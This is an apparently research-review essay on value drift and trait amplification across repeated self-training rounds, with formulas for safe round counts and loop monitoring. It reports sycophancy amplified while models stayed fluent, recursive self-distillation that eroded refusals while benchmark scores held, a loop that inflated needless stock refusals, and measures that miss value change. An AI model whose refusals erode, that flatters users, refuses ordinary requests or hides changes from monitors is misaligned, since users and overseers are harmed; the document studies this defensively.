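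Comparing models from different developers is less informative. *Artificial Hivemind* examined answers from 25 models to open-ended requests and found that a group of the 50 most similar answers typically came from about eight models. Models that had drifted independently should overlap less. But these models share much of their pretraining text, and Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much the similarity means. Their reanalysis contradicts the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, that metaphors about time fall into only two clusters.

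### From text to values

Rare values can disappear in the same way as rare words, as long as a model copies its data faithfully and no judge intervenes. A value that appears in five of a round's answers has a 42 percent chance of vanishing from the data within ten rounds, however many other answers there are. Losses in one area may not spread to others. When Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, 18 of the 21 significant effects were within a single type of text. But they measured quality and diversity, which may not capture how values are linked across topics.

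Measures of text do not reliably show whether a value has survived. In the recursive experiments of Guo, Shang and colleagues, wording and structure became less varied while meaning changed little. In Olmo 3, meaning narrowed while the variety of wording held steady or increased. *REI* (2026) reports a similar pattern under reinforcement learning, with diversity lost mainly in ideas. An assistant could therefore recommend candour every time in different words, and a count of distinct phrases would not detect the repetition. Roe and colleagues found that a model's output at first became less predictable even as DPO strengthened a trait.

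Even a measure of diversity in meaning can miss disagreement between answers. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think version of Olmo 3 lost 78 percent of its diversity by this measure, but its answers to the same prompt still often contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model still expressed several points of view or was simply inconsistent.

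The training loops also differ from repeated AI feedback. Shumailov and colleagues and Guo, Shang and colleagues mostly discarded old data, and keeping it greatly reduces drift. Neither they nor Kovač and colleagues used a judge that ranked answers by a set of principles. The Olmo 3 measurements include preference training, but only one pass of it. *DIVE* used a maths answer key as its judge.

With an answer key, developers can also separate harmful losses of diversity from useful ones. On one set of programming problems, only 38 percent of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost was variety among correct solutions, and the rest disappeared because the model made fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, variety among correct answers made up 83 percent of the loss. Advice about telling a friend an unwelcome truth has no answer key, so a developer who sees tactful answers disappear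 has to decide whether they were errors or a legitimate alternative.

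## What happens to values over repeated rounds

Some research groups have followed traits directly over repeated training, from superstition to willingness to help with harmful requests. In most of their experiments a trait ends at a new level, which several forces could explain. Each force should leave a different pattern across runs:

| Force | Runs from the same start | Runs from different starts | With larger samples |
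|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Move apart, while their average stays where it was | Each wanders from its own start | Runs move less |
| Selection by a fixed judge | All move towards the judge's preference | All move towards the judge's preference | Runs agree more closely |
| Prior bias | All move towards the level the model favours | Low starts rise and high starts fall | The movement slows down |
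| Exaggeration of the majority | Agree, unless the start is close to an even split | Starts above half rise and starts below half fall | Runs agree more closely |

The most useful check is the average trait score over many runs from the same starting model, because drift leaves it unchanged and the other forces usually move it. Forces can also act together. If a model breaks down, a grader may give its garbled output a high score for the trait.

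### Seven traits under repeated imitation

In the broadest test, Roe and colleagues implanted a trait in a model, then trained a series of successors, each on its predecessor's output. They tested seven traits: a mystical, effusive tone (which they call bliss), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a general tendency to give harmful advice. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They counted a run as amplification if the trait's score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above that of the first, seeded model. They chose 15 points to exceed the scoring noise.

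The experiments used two plain imitation methods and direct preference optimization (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, a model answered questions about personal dilemmas and its successor learned to reproduce the answers. In the document version, the model continued neutral opening lines into free-form documents. Both imitation methods normally used restarted training.

Under imitation, traits mostly persisted or faded. They were amplified in only 12 of 270 document runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for harmful advice. The clearest cases were in a 32-billion-parameter model with 30 documents per round. With 50 documents per round, the same traits held steady or faded.

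The results of fine-tuning on answers were just as fragile. Superstition rose in runs with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made traits more stable. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing.

The researchers then repeated cases of amplification from the fine-tuning runs with new random seeds. In one case of superstition, none of ten repeats showed amplification, and in one case of sycophancy, five of ten did. Each of these repeats began from the same seeded model as the original run. In a second set, the researchers also trained the seeded model again. Over all the cases they repeated, amplification recurred this often:

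| Trait | Same seeded model | Retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstition | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

### How much of this is drift

The small-sample runs look partly like genetic drift, although Roe and colleagues do not analyse their results that way. If a trait appears in 40 percent of answers, drift over four rounds would typically move it by about 17 percentage points with 30 independent answers per round, by 6 points with 250 and by 3 points with 1,000. A rise of 15 points would occur in about a fifth of runs with 30 answers per round and practically never with 1,000. These figures are only a guide, because a score from 1 to 100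 measures intensity as well as frequency. Amplification did appear mainly in the small samples, which is consistent with drift.

The failed repeats are also consistent with drift. The researchers chose those cases because the trait had risen, and if luck caused the rise, most repeats should not reproduce it.

But drift alone would leave the average unchanged, whereas in these experiments traits faded far more often than they grew stronger. The obvious explanation is a pull back towards the original model's ordinary behaviour, since that model showed little of most of these traits and every round restarted from it. This pull also weakens as samples grow, so drift and prior bias both predict that large samples will be stable, and we can't use that stability to distinguish between them.

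Drift explains the rise in hopelessness poorly. Hopelessness rose in two thirds of the restarted repeats, whereas drift from 40 percent, with 40 answers per round, would raise a trait by 15 points after six rounds in only about one run in five. Breakdown is a better explanation, because the amplified models mostly produced loops of apology or repeated tokens, and a successor that imitates repetitive text tends to repeat itself more. Similarly, one run with a near-perfect score for superstition ended in rows of lucky emojis.

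Sycophancy is the worrying exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent while they praised dangerous decisions, such as stopping medication. Loss of coherence, which Roe and colleagues suggest is a natural deterrent to amplification, would not have revealed the problem in these models.

The right-hand column of the table reflects the seeding more than the later rounds. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples took it past 80. Because the curve is so steep, a retrained seeded model often lacked the trait altogether, so later rounds had nothing to amplify. A geneticist would call this a founder effect, in which a few individuals determine what traits a new population starts with.

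The values tended to fade, and with a few dozen answers per round, drift probably added scatter to that trend. If the effective population size $N_e$ had been in the hundreds, the scatter would have been too small to notice over so few rounds.

### When the newest model always wins

The DPO runs gave very different results. In each round, Roe and colleagues paired an answer from the latest model, marked as the winner, with one from the original model, marked as the loser. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 40 to 160 pairs per round, and each round continued from the previous one.

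Superstition and bliss rose strongly, in some runs to extreme levels. Misanthropy rose moderately, and harmful advice hardly rose at all. In the main superstition experiment, every run with 80 or more pairs per round showed amplification. More data therefore made amplification more reliable, which is the opposite of what happened under imitation and of what drift predicts. The trait was amplified even though scores in early rounds were very close to the original model's.

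This is selection, but the judge rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, rather than superstition as such. The seed examples therefore set the direction, and each round pushes the model further along it. When the seed examples were blissful, bliss spread under the same judge. Amplification also occurred when the losing answers came from the model two rounds back, which is closer to how a company might compare recent versions.

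When every round restarted from the original model, the effect mostly vanished. The one exception used a large data set and a constant learning rate (the size of each training step), but its scores stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues conclude that limiting continued training may be a good defence.

However, the experiment changed both the starting weights and the reference model. DPO's reference was always the model at the start of the round, so restarting each round from the original model also made it the reference. A run that continued from the latest weights but kept the original reference would show which change matters more.

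Amplification requires a consistent preference as well as continued training. A continued-training version of the document loop, which had no winners and losers, produced no amplification.

The trait's growth was also harder to detect in the DPO runs, because coherence scores mostly stayed high. In the cases that Roe and colleagues examined closely, however, the sentences had become very short by the fourth round. They consider DPO the most concerning of their settings because a model can become more biased and still appear to work.

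### Refusals that wear away

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) found an even larger change in a training loop with no ranking step. In self-distillation, one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt plus some extra text, here a short cue, and the student receives only the prompt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes both teacher and student for the next update.

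The training set was 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely. The researchers tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, 440 unsafe requests that did not include those 20. With a harmless cue, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent in Alibaba's Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. These figures are averages over three random seeds, with the teacher writing the training answers. When the student wrote them, compliance still reached 47 to 73 percent.

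Abdel Sadek and colleagues took these figures from the point in training with the highest validation scores, leaving out any model that gave nonsensical output more than 5 percent of the time. With longer training, the output eventually degenerates.

Drift is an unlikely cause. Each update used one prompt and one answer, so chance alone should have scattered the runs, but the averages rose steeply in both models. The direction also depended on the cue. A control cue that discouraged the model from helping either lowered harmful behaviour or left it about where it began. If the models had been returning to a default level, the cue should not have mattered so much. The pattern most resembles selection, with the gap between teacher and student taking the place of a judge's preference.

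Training on safe answers can produce unsafe ones because the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including those that never appear in the sampled answer. A compliant opening can therefore become more likely even if none appears in the data. The researchers found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins. They hypothesize that the cue shifts these tokens slightly and that repetition enlarges the shift.

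When added to the original model's prompt, the harmless cues lowered compliance or left it unchanged, so a developer who checked only their immediate effect would have found nothing wrong.

Preliminary runs on randomly generated harmless prompts did not produce misalignment, but some specially chosen harmless prompts did. Adding random harmless prompts to the harmful ones gave no protection, as one would expect if anchor data protect only the traits they cover. In a more realistic version, where a simulated user gave friendly feedback and accepted refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31 to as much as 64 percent. Within the Qwen3 family, the increase grew with model size, up to 32 billion parameters.

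Constitutional AI also trains on answers that a model wrote with extra text, such as a principle, in its prompt. Most of these principles discourage harm, as the control cue did, so the experiment doesn't imply that a constitution would erode refusals. It does suggest that the plain meaning of the extra text is a poor guide to the effect of many rounds of training on those answers.

### Which stage of training sets values

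Experiments with a single pass of training help explain why imitation and preference training behave so differently. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics through fine-tuning and then preference training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. The paper uses "drift" for any change in values, random or not.

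Fine-tuning set most of the values, and did so early. Training on WildChat, a data set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first 9 percent of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both data sets were created to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

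Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two popular data sets then changed little because the winning and losing answers differed mostly in style. This somewhat understates the change, since one of the three methods they tried raised support by 27 points on climate change.

They next wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO now had a strong effect. Training the model to prefer supportive answers raised its support for immigration by 53 points. Training it to prefer opposing answers moved it only part of the way towards opposition, because the fine-tuned model had leaned towards support. Another method, PPO, which also penalises distance from the fine-tuned model, hardly moved it in either direction.

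This fits the formula for selection by a judge, in which only mixed pairs have an effect. In Roe and colleagues' DPO loop, the winner and loser came from different models, so the pairs kept differing in ways that selection could act on.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the chance view's assumption that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each. They compared five sequences of fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

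All five sequences exaggerated the majority group's share of answers on questions that the training data covered. If 70 percent of the examples gave one group's answer, the trained model typically sided with that group on more than 70 percent of questions. The result held when the researchers compared full probabilities instead of the model's top answers, and when they changed the random seed. On questions outside the training data, the models also moved towards the majority group, but by less.

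Over repeated rounds, a model that copies in this way would push each opinion towards whichever side began ahead. Sampling error would matter mainly near an even split, where it could decide which side begins ahead. Liu and colleagues did not run repeated rounds, but they found that exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. This may partly explain why Roe and colleagues saw so little amplification in free-form imitation. The two tasks were very different, since Liu's models chose an option number and Roe's wrote advice.

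They also tested whether later training could undo a preference. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought the model close to an even split, whatever its starting preference. DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed the model's preference, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to the middle. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture could restore the balance. A loop of fine-tuning rounds should therefore be easier to correct than one of preference training rounds.

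A preference can even pass to another model through data that never mention it. Liu and colleagues used trained teacher models to answer 5,000 questions each from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school maths, then trained smaller student models on those answers. The students' opinions shifted toward their teachers' for every combination of topic, training sequence, student and test.

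### Different starts, similar ends

The clearest sign of prior bias is that low starting levels rise and high ones fall. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. They began with 50 short instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had the model write five new ones from each. They repeated this twice more on the results, ending with 6,250 instructions, and did not change the model's weights at any point.

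One measure of gender bias compares the meaning of each instruction with typically male and typically female examples. On this measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 for the least biased starting point and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 for the most biased. A second measure counts stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations. On that measure, bias rose from 0.200 to 0.342 for the lowest starting point and stayed near 0.54 for the highest.

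Kattamuri and colleagues emphasise that the two measures diverge, and the level at which bias settles does depend on the measure. But on both, the gap between the runs that started with the least and most bias shrank by roughly half. This is what we would expect from prior bias, and it resembles Kovač and colleagues' results on political tweets, where loops with different leanings seemed to approach a common point. The evidence is thin because it covers only three generations of one small model, and the run that started with the most bias was still some way from settling when the experiment stopped.

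In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) retrained the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, over five rounds. They used 27,752 short biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. In one loop, the model completed each human-written biography from its first 30 tokens and then trained on the result. Its score on a general test of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02, and the gap in how reliably it recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13 to 19. In a second loop, the model wrote whole biographies after reading three examples. The bias score peaked at 0.79 in the third round and ended at 0.71, while the gap in recognising professions rose at first and then returned almost to its starting level.

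Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures show any damage. The first round of the first loop supports this, since the bias score rose to 0.65 while accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed at 42 percent. Later rounds support it less well, because by the fifth, accuracy had fallen to 32 percent in the first loop and to 25 percent in the second, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Perplexity kept improving, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, which presumably became easier to predict as it became more uniform.

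With almost 28,000 biographies per round, drift should barely affect a common association, so something else must have pushed the bias score up. Because both loops began from the same trained model, and so with the same level of bias, they can't show whether the bias was moving toward a fixed point or whether each round exaggerated the existing majority.

In a third kind of loop, the model passes on written instructions instead of weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six commercial models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then adopted it, wrote another draft or declared the work finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times, 54 runs in all, varying the instructions about what to aim for. One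 GPT-4o run continued for 101 versions.

The wording of the prompts changed much more than the values they stated. In GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30 percent of the distinct words in each prompt were new, although the prompts didn't get longer. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, and GPT-4o's prompts still included them after more than 100 revisions. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt at some point dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledgment of uncertainty.

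The values did not scramble quickly, although only one prompt passes from each version to the next. That looks like the tightest possible bottleneck, and drift through it should scramble values quickly. The likely reason it didn't is that the weights also carried values. They stayed the same throughout, so every rewrite drew on the same underlying model. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values outside the loop, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, which is again what prior bias predicts.

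The changes in wording look like drift, or at least like change without consequences. Stroganov compared answers under successive GPT-4o prompts, using the model as a blind judge. In all 20 comparisons, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict, so the test showed no reliable preference between versions. Similarly, some mutations alter a gene's sequence but not the protein it makes.

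These findings are about how the prompts describe values. A model can behave less honestly even if its instructions still include the word "honesty", and Stroganov says the study did not measure whether this happened.

### Training on a constitution

Repeated training on feedback guided by a constitution is the case that matters most here, and it has the least evidence. Zhang measured the effects of a single round on Llama 3-8B. Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 71 percent of the time before the round and 42 percent after it. The average score for helpfulness in conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

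The lower attack rate is the expected result of selecting for harmlessness, and the drop in helpfulness looks like a side effect. A second round would also have trained on the repeated closing sentences, which Zhang traced to emojis in the rewrites, unless someone had removed them. Because this was a single run of one round, it can't show how much repeated runs would differ, or whether the gain in harmlessness would continue, level off or reverse in later rounds.

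Comparing successive commercial models is a rough substitute for a long experiment. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how older and newer versions in six model families weigh five values against each other. Autonomy lost weight in five families and honesty in four, while equity gained weight in five and safety in four. The paper treats the agreement between competitors as a sign of consistent movement.

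That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If each family were equally likely to move up or down, at least five of the six would agree on a given value 22 percent of the time. Across five values, you would expect about one such case by chance, and the paper found two. Even a real trend would not show what a self-training loop does by itself, because developers change their data, methods and goals between versions.

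No published experiment appears to have run many rounds of constitutional training and measured the model's values after each one. *Living constitutions* (2026), which covers a similar subject, proposes a process for continually revising a model's constitution while recording which provisions people still dispute. It tests the stability of that process by simulating the people involved, but leaves repeated training runs to future work because of the effort required.

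To separate the four forces, an experiment would need at least two starting levels of a trait, several random seeds for each level, two sample sizes, and a second judge with the opposite preference. That comes to dozens of loops, each with several rounds of training. Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models, so this many runs is feasible for small models, but none of their loops used a constitution.

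## How many rounds are safe

No single number of rounds is safe, because the limit depends on how far chance and the judge move a trait in each round and on how much change the developer will accept. Published round counts are also hard to compare, because a round can be almost any amount of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 300 training steps on 9,600 pairs of answers per round. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) used 20 steps. In the self-distillation loop of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the teacher changed after every step, so a round was one step on one answer. The models that complied with 94 and 97 percent of harmful requests had been through 80 and 120 of these rounds, or four and six passes through the 20 training prompts.

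A developer can still calculate a limit for a particular loop and a particular trait.

### A limit for drift

Drift removes a fraction $1/N_e$ of the remaining variation per round. To keep at least a share $k$ of it on average, the number of rounds $t$ can be at most

$$t=\frac{\ln k}{\ln(1-1/N_e)}\approx -N_e\ln k$$

Self-training can run for about $0.05N_e$ rounds while keeping 95 percent of the initial diversity. That is one round when $N_e$ is 20, five when it is 100 and about 50 when it is 1,000.

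The 95 percent figure is a choice, and it allows more drift than it seems to. At that limit, the frequency of an evenly split trait has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so one loop could easily end up at 61 percent candour and another at 39. A developer who wants a standard deviation of at most 5 points can run only about $0.01N_e$ rounds, which is ten rounds when $N_e$ is 1,000.

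Rare values need a separate check, because they contribute so little to $H$ that it barely falls when they disappear. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula for faithful copying, a value that starts with 5 independent examples per round has at least a 95 percent chance of lasting two rounds. With 10 examples, it has at least that chance of lasting five rounds, and with 20, eleven. So if $N_e$ is 500 and a value appears in 2 percent of answers, or 10 examples, the rule for overall variation allows 25 rounds but the rule for that value allows only five.

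### A limit for selection

While a trait is rare, selection multiplies its odds by about $1+s$ each round. Going from 1 to 10 percent means multiplying the odds by 11, and the natural logarithm of 11 is about 2.4, so the trait gets there in about

$$t\approx\frac{2.4}{\ln(1+s)}$$

| Share of mixed pairs in which the judge picks the trait | $s$ | Rounds from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | about 120 |
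| 55% | 0.1 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 13 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 to 4 |

The end point of 10 percent is also a choice. It might be fine for a verbal habit but far too high for help with building weapons. With the 55 percent judge, a trait grows from 1 to 2 percent in seven or eight rounds. Common traits move faster in percentage points, and the same judge takes a trait from 50 to 60 percent in four rounds.

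These figures assume that the next model reproduces the mix of winning answers. DPO can move a trait much faster, so it is safer to measure the change over a real round than to infer it from the judge's choices. The trait in the earlier example starts at 30 percent. Twenty separate repeats of one round leave it at 36 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. The average shift adds 0.27 to the log-odds. If each round adds the same amount, the trait will pass 50 percent during the fourth round. The spread gives an $N_e$ of about 84, which allows four rounds before the expected loss of variation exceeds 5 percent.

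The smaller limit applies, which is three rounds if the developer wants the trait to remain a minority. The estimate is worth repeating along the way, since the push measured in the first round may change, especially if the model is its own judge.

### Round counts in practice

Yuan and colleagues ran two self-generated rounds and reported gains in both. Chen and colleagues ran three and saw the gains reverse in the last.

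They began with models that had already been through DPO, and used each model as its own judge. An answer's score was based on how much more likely it had become in the model's latest round of training, minus a penalty for length. For each prompt the model wrote 16 answers, and training used the best and the worst. The researchers then measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to its own, with a correction for length:

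| Starting model | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |

Chen and colleagues point out that self-rewarding models and another method, SPPO, also improved for only three iterations. Chen's group would count these as two, because it excludes the initial DPO training.

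They suspect that reusing the same prompts caused the drop, and one of their comparisons supports this. When they trained Zephyr twice on its original preference data, with no self-generated answers, its score fell from 13.4 percent after the first round to 5.0 percent after the second. Reusing data can evidently lower scores a lot without any drift. Anchor data from the original set did not prevent the third-round drop, even though it made up half of Zephyr's training pairs and a tenth of Llama 3's.

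*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) is closer to repeated constitutional training, although it has no critique or ranking step. Llama 2 7B answered questions with 16 written principles and a few worked examples in its prompt, and was then trained to give the same answers without them. The new model wrote the answers for the next round. Performance improved for three to five rounds, but the quality of free-form writing fell between the fifth and the seventh. The number of rounds may not fully explain these results, because the researchers divided the same 7,500 questions among the rounds. Each round had about 1,070 questions in a seven-round loop and 2,500 in a three-round loop.

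The loop also made refusals more common. Two of the five worked examples were refusals, and after three rounds about 60 percent of the answers were stock statements that an AI language model was unable to help. When the researchers instead drew examples at random from a pool of 48 that included five refusals, the figure was 23 percent. Both figures are well above the refusals' share of the examples, probably because a stock refusal fits almost any question and is easy to learn. Scores on a multiple-choice test of harmlessness hardly changed, from 62 percent after three rounds to 59 percent after seven, a difference of two questions.

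Nothing in the theory makes three rounds a natural limit. In the guarantee from *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the remaining error depends on the number of examples per round and halves when that number quadruples. Some later loops have also lasted longer, at least on reasoning tasks. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, had models solve each maths problem many times and treated the most common answer as correct. With new problems in every round, Llama 3.1 8B improved over five rounds, from 55.0 to 57.8 percent on a standard test. Mathstral 7B, which was trained on the same problems each round, rose from 66.7 to 68.6 percent in two rounds and slipped to 68.2 in the third. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that new prompts help.

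Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, reached a similar conclusion about self-play, in which one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them. An earlier method, R-Zero, typically stalled or declined after three rounds. Li and colleagues kept a record of every earlier question, penalised new ones that needed the same solution method, and mixed some old questions into training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.7 in maths after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, also argue that self-play plateaus quickly unless each round gives the model more to learn.

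The three-round pattern probably comes more from repetitive data than from the number of rounds. But these longer runs measured reasoning, so none of them shows that five rounds are safe for values.

Lin's results suggest that safety shouldn't be measured in rounds at all. In one long run on programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Training in 20-step rounds produced the same rise and fall across several random seeds. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent it. The reward came from a program that tested the code, so the collapse didn't require a biased AI judge. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that the dynamics of optimisation are enough to make a model get worse during self-training.

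Letting the model decide when to stop would be a mistake. In Stroganov's experiments on models that rewrite their own instructions, both Claude models declared the work finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in 11 percent of runs. The stopping point depended more on the model than on the goal it was given.

### Scores that hold while values change

Developers usually stop adding rounds when a performance score levels off. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasted training, but a poor test of whether the model's values have changed.

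The clearest evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose misaligned models maintained their performance on grade-school maths and on following precise instructions. A developer who tracked only those two scores would have seen little change while the models went from refusing most harmful requests to accepting nearly all of them.

A score reflects only the traits that affect it, so a candid model and a tactful one get the same mark on a maths test. Scores on two performance tests can also move in opposite directions. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions was still rising after seven rounds in the best version of the method, although free-form writing had already begun to decline. The paper attributes this to increasing certainty in the model's next-word predictions. This helps when the task is to pick one option and hurts when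 the answer should be long and varied.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its data, further training behaves like self-distillation. If that is right, the rounds after a plateau resemble the loop that wore away refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment. This is only an analogy, because their loop gave the teacher an extra cue, but it suggests that developers should treat a plateau as a reason to stop.

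A falling score is equally weak evidence about a model's values. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers less favorably in the third round, but the models may have become repetitive while their values stayed the same.

### What each safeguard changes

Some safeguards weaken drift and others weaken selection, so it matters which of the two sets the limit.

Restarting can remove the limit on safe rounds, but only if every round both starts from the original model and trains on the original model's answers. Neither errors nor improvements can then build up across rounds. If the weights restart but the training answers come from the latest model, errors still pass to the next round through the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly tested the role of the teacher, the model that supplies those answers. When they kept the original model as the teacher, compliance with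 harmful requests did not rise.

About ten relevant anchor examples per round keep the long-run loss of variation near 5 percent, so a developer who tolerates that much loss no longer needs to limit the number of rounds because of drift. Selection is harder to counter. With the 55 percent judge and a trait that starts at 1 percent in both the loop and the anchor data, a 5 percent anchor means the trait reaches 10 percent after about 40 rounds instead of 25. With a 10 percent anchor, the trait levels off at about 6 percent.

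Adding prompts about a rare value raises the $N_e$ for that value, and the drift limit rises in proportion as long as the answers are independent. But training noise caps this limit. If training noise alone corresponds to an $N_e$ of 120, adding prompts cannot raise the limit above six rounds at the 95 percent tolerance. Extra prompts also don't correct a biased judge, which will apply the same bias to more answers.

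A judge independent of the model keeps $s$ from changing as the model changes, so a limit calculated at the start should remain roughly valid. Independence doesn't make $s$ zero, however. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* considers it an open question whether a model that trains its own checker escapes the circularity or just moves it elsewhere. Several unrelated judges can reduce $s$ if their biases differ. If one judge picks a trait in 60 percent of mixed pairs and another in 48 percent, assigning pairs to them at random gives an average of 54 percent. The trait then takes about 31 rounds to rise from 1 to 10 percent, compared with 13 under the first judge alone.

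In the example with an $N_e$ of 84, pooling answers from five parallel runs raises the drift limit from four rounds to 21. But five times the computation would add no safe rounds, because the judge or the model's own bias pushes all five runs the same way and the selection limit stays at three.

### Monitoring a loop

The most important rule is to compare each new model with the original, because slow changes are easy to miss between rounds. Suppose the share of candid answers starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point per round, and the developer tests every model on 1,000 independent answers. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points, so a comparison of consecutive rounds is unlikely to detect the drop. After ten rounds the total drop is 10 points, which a comparison with the original model would detect easily.

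*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system built on this principle. Its main measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares a current response with the original model's. The index is a weighted average of changes in meaning (38 percent of the weight), the statistical distribution of responses (29 percent), layout and length (21 percent) and vocabulary (12 percent). "Drift" here means any departure from the original, random or not. The system halts the process if the index passes a threshold, 0.44 in the paper's tests, or if a response breaks every rule in an explicit set. It also estimates the risk that quality will fall back below its earlier peak.

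Sahoo and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 189 tasks split equally between programming, maths and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles per task. Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in maths, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three areas. Because most of the improvement came early, the researchers suggest a limit of about five to seven cycles.

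That suggestion doesn't transfer directly to training loops. In each cycle, the system evaluates a response and prompts the model for a better one, and the paper describes no training of the weights between cycles. The tests also left out traits such as candour, sycophancy or willingness to help with harmful requests. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so we can't tell whether they kept the index low. The paper gives two figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 27.5 percent and 91.5 percent, which makes it hard to judge how soon the process levels off.

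The index could miss a change in values. "Tell him tonight" and "don't tell him tonight" have nearly the same words and layout, while the same advice rewritten as a long list would look very different. To detect a change in values, a developer should therefore grade the content of the advice as well as track a general measure of change.

A single run can't distinguish a consistent push from drift, but repeated runs of the same round can, and five may be enough. If the standard deviation between models is 5 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect a 6-point shift. With 20 runs the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and a shift of that size stands out clearly.

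Rare behaviours require large tests. The number of independent answers needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, if it occurs at rate $p$, is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a developer needs about 300 answers if it occurs 1 percent of the time and about 3,000 if it occurs 0.1 percent of the time. The prompts must be ones that could bring out the behaviour, so 300 cooking questions wouldn't show whether a model helps with weapons. Measuring a change takes far more data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent, a developer would need about 2,300 answers from each of the two models being compared.

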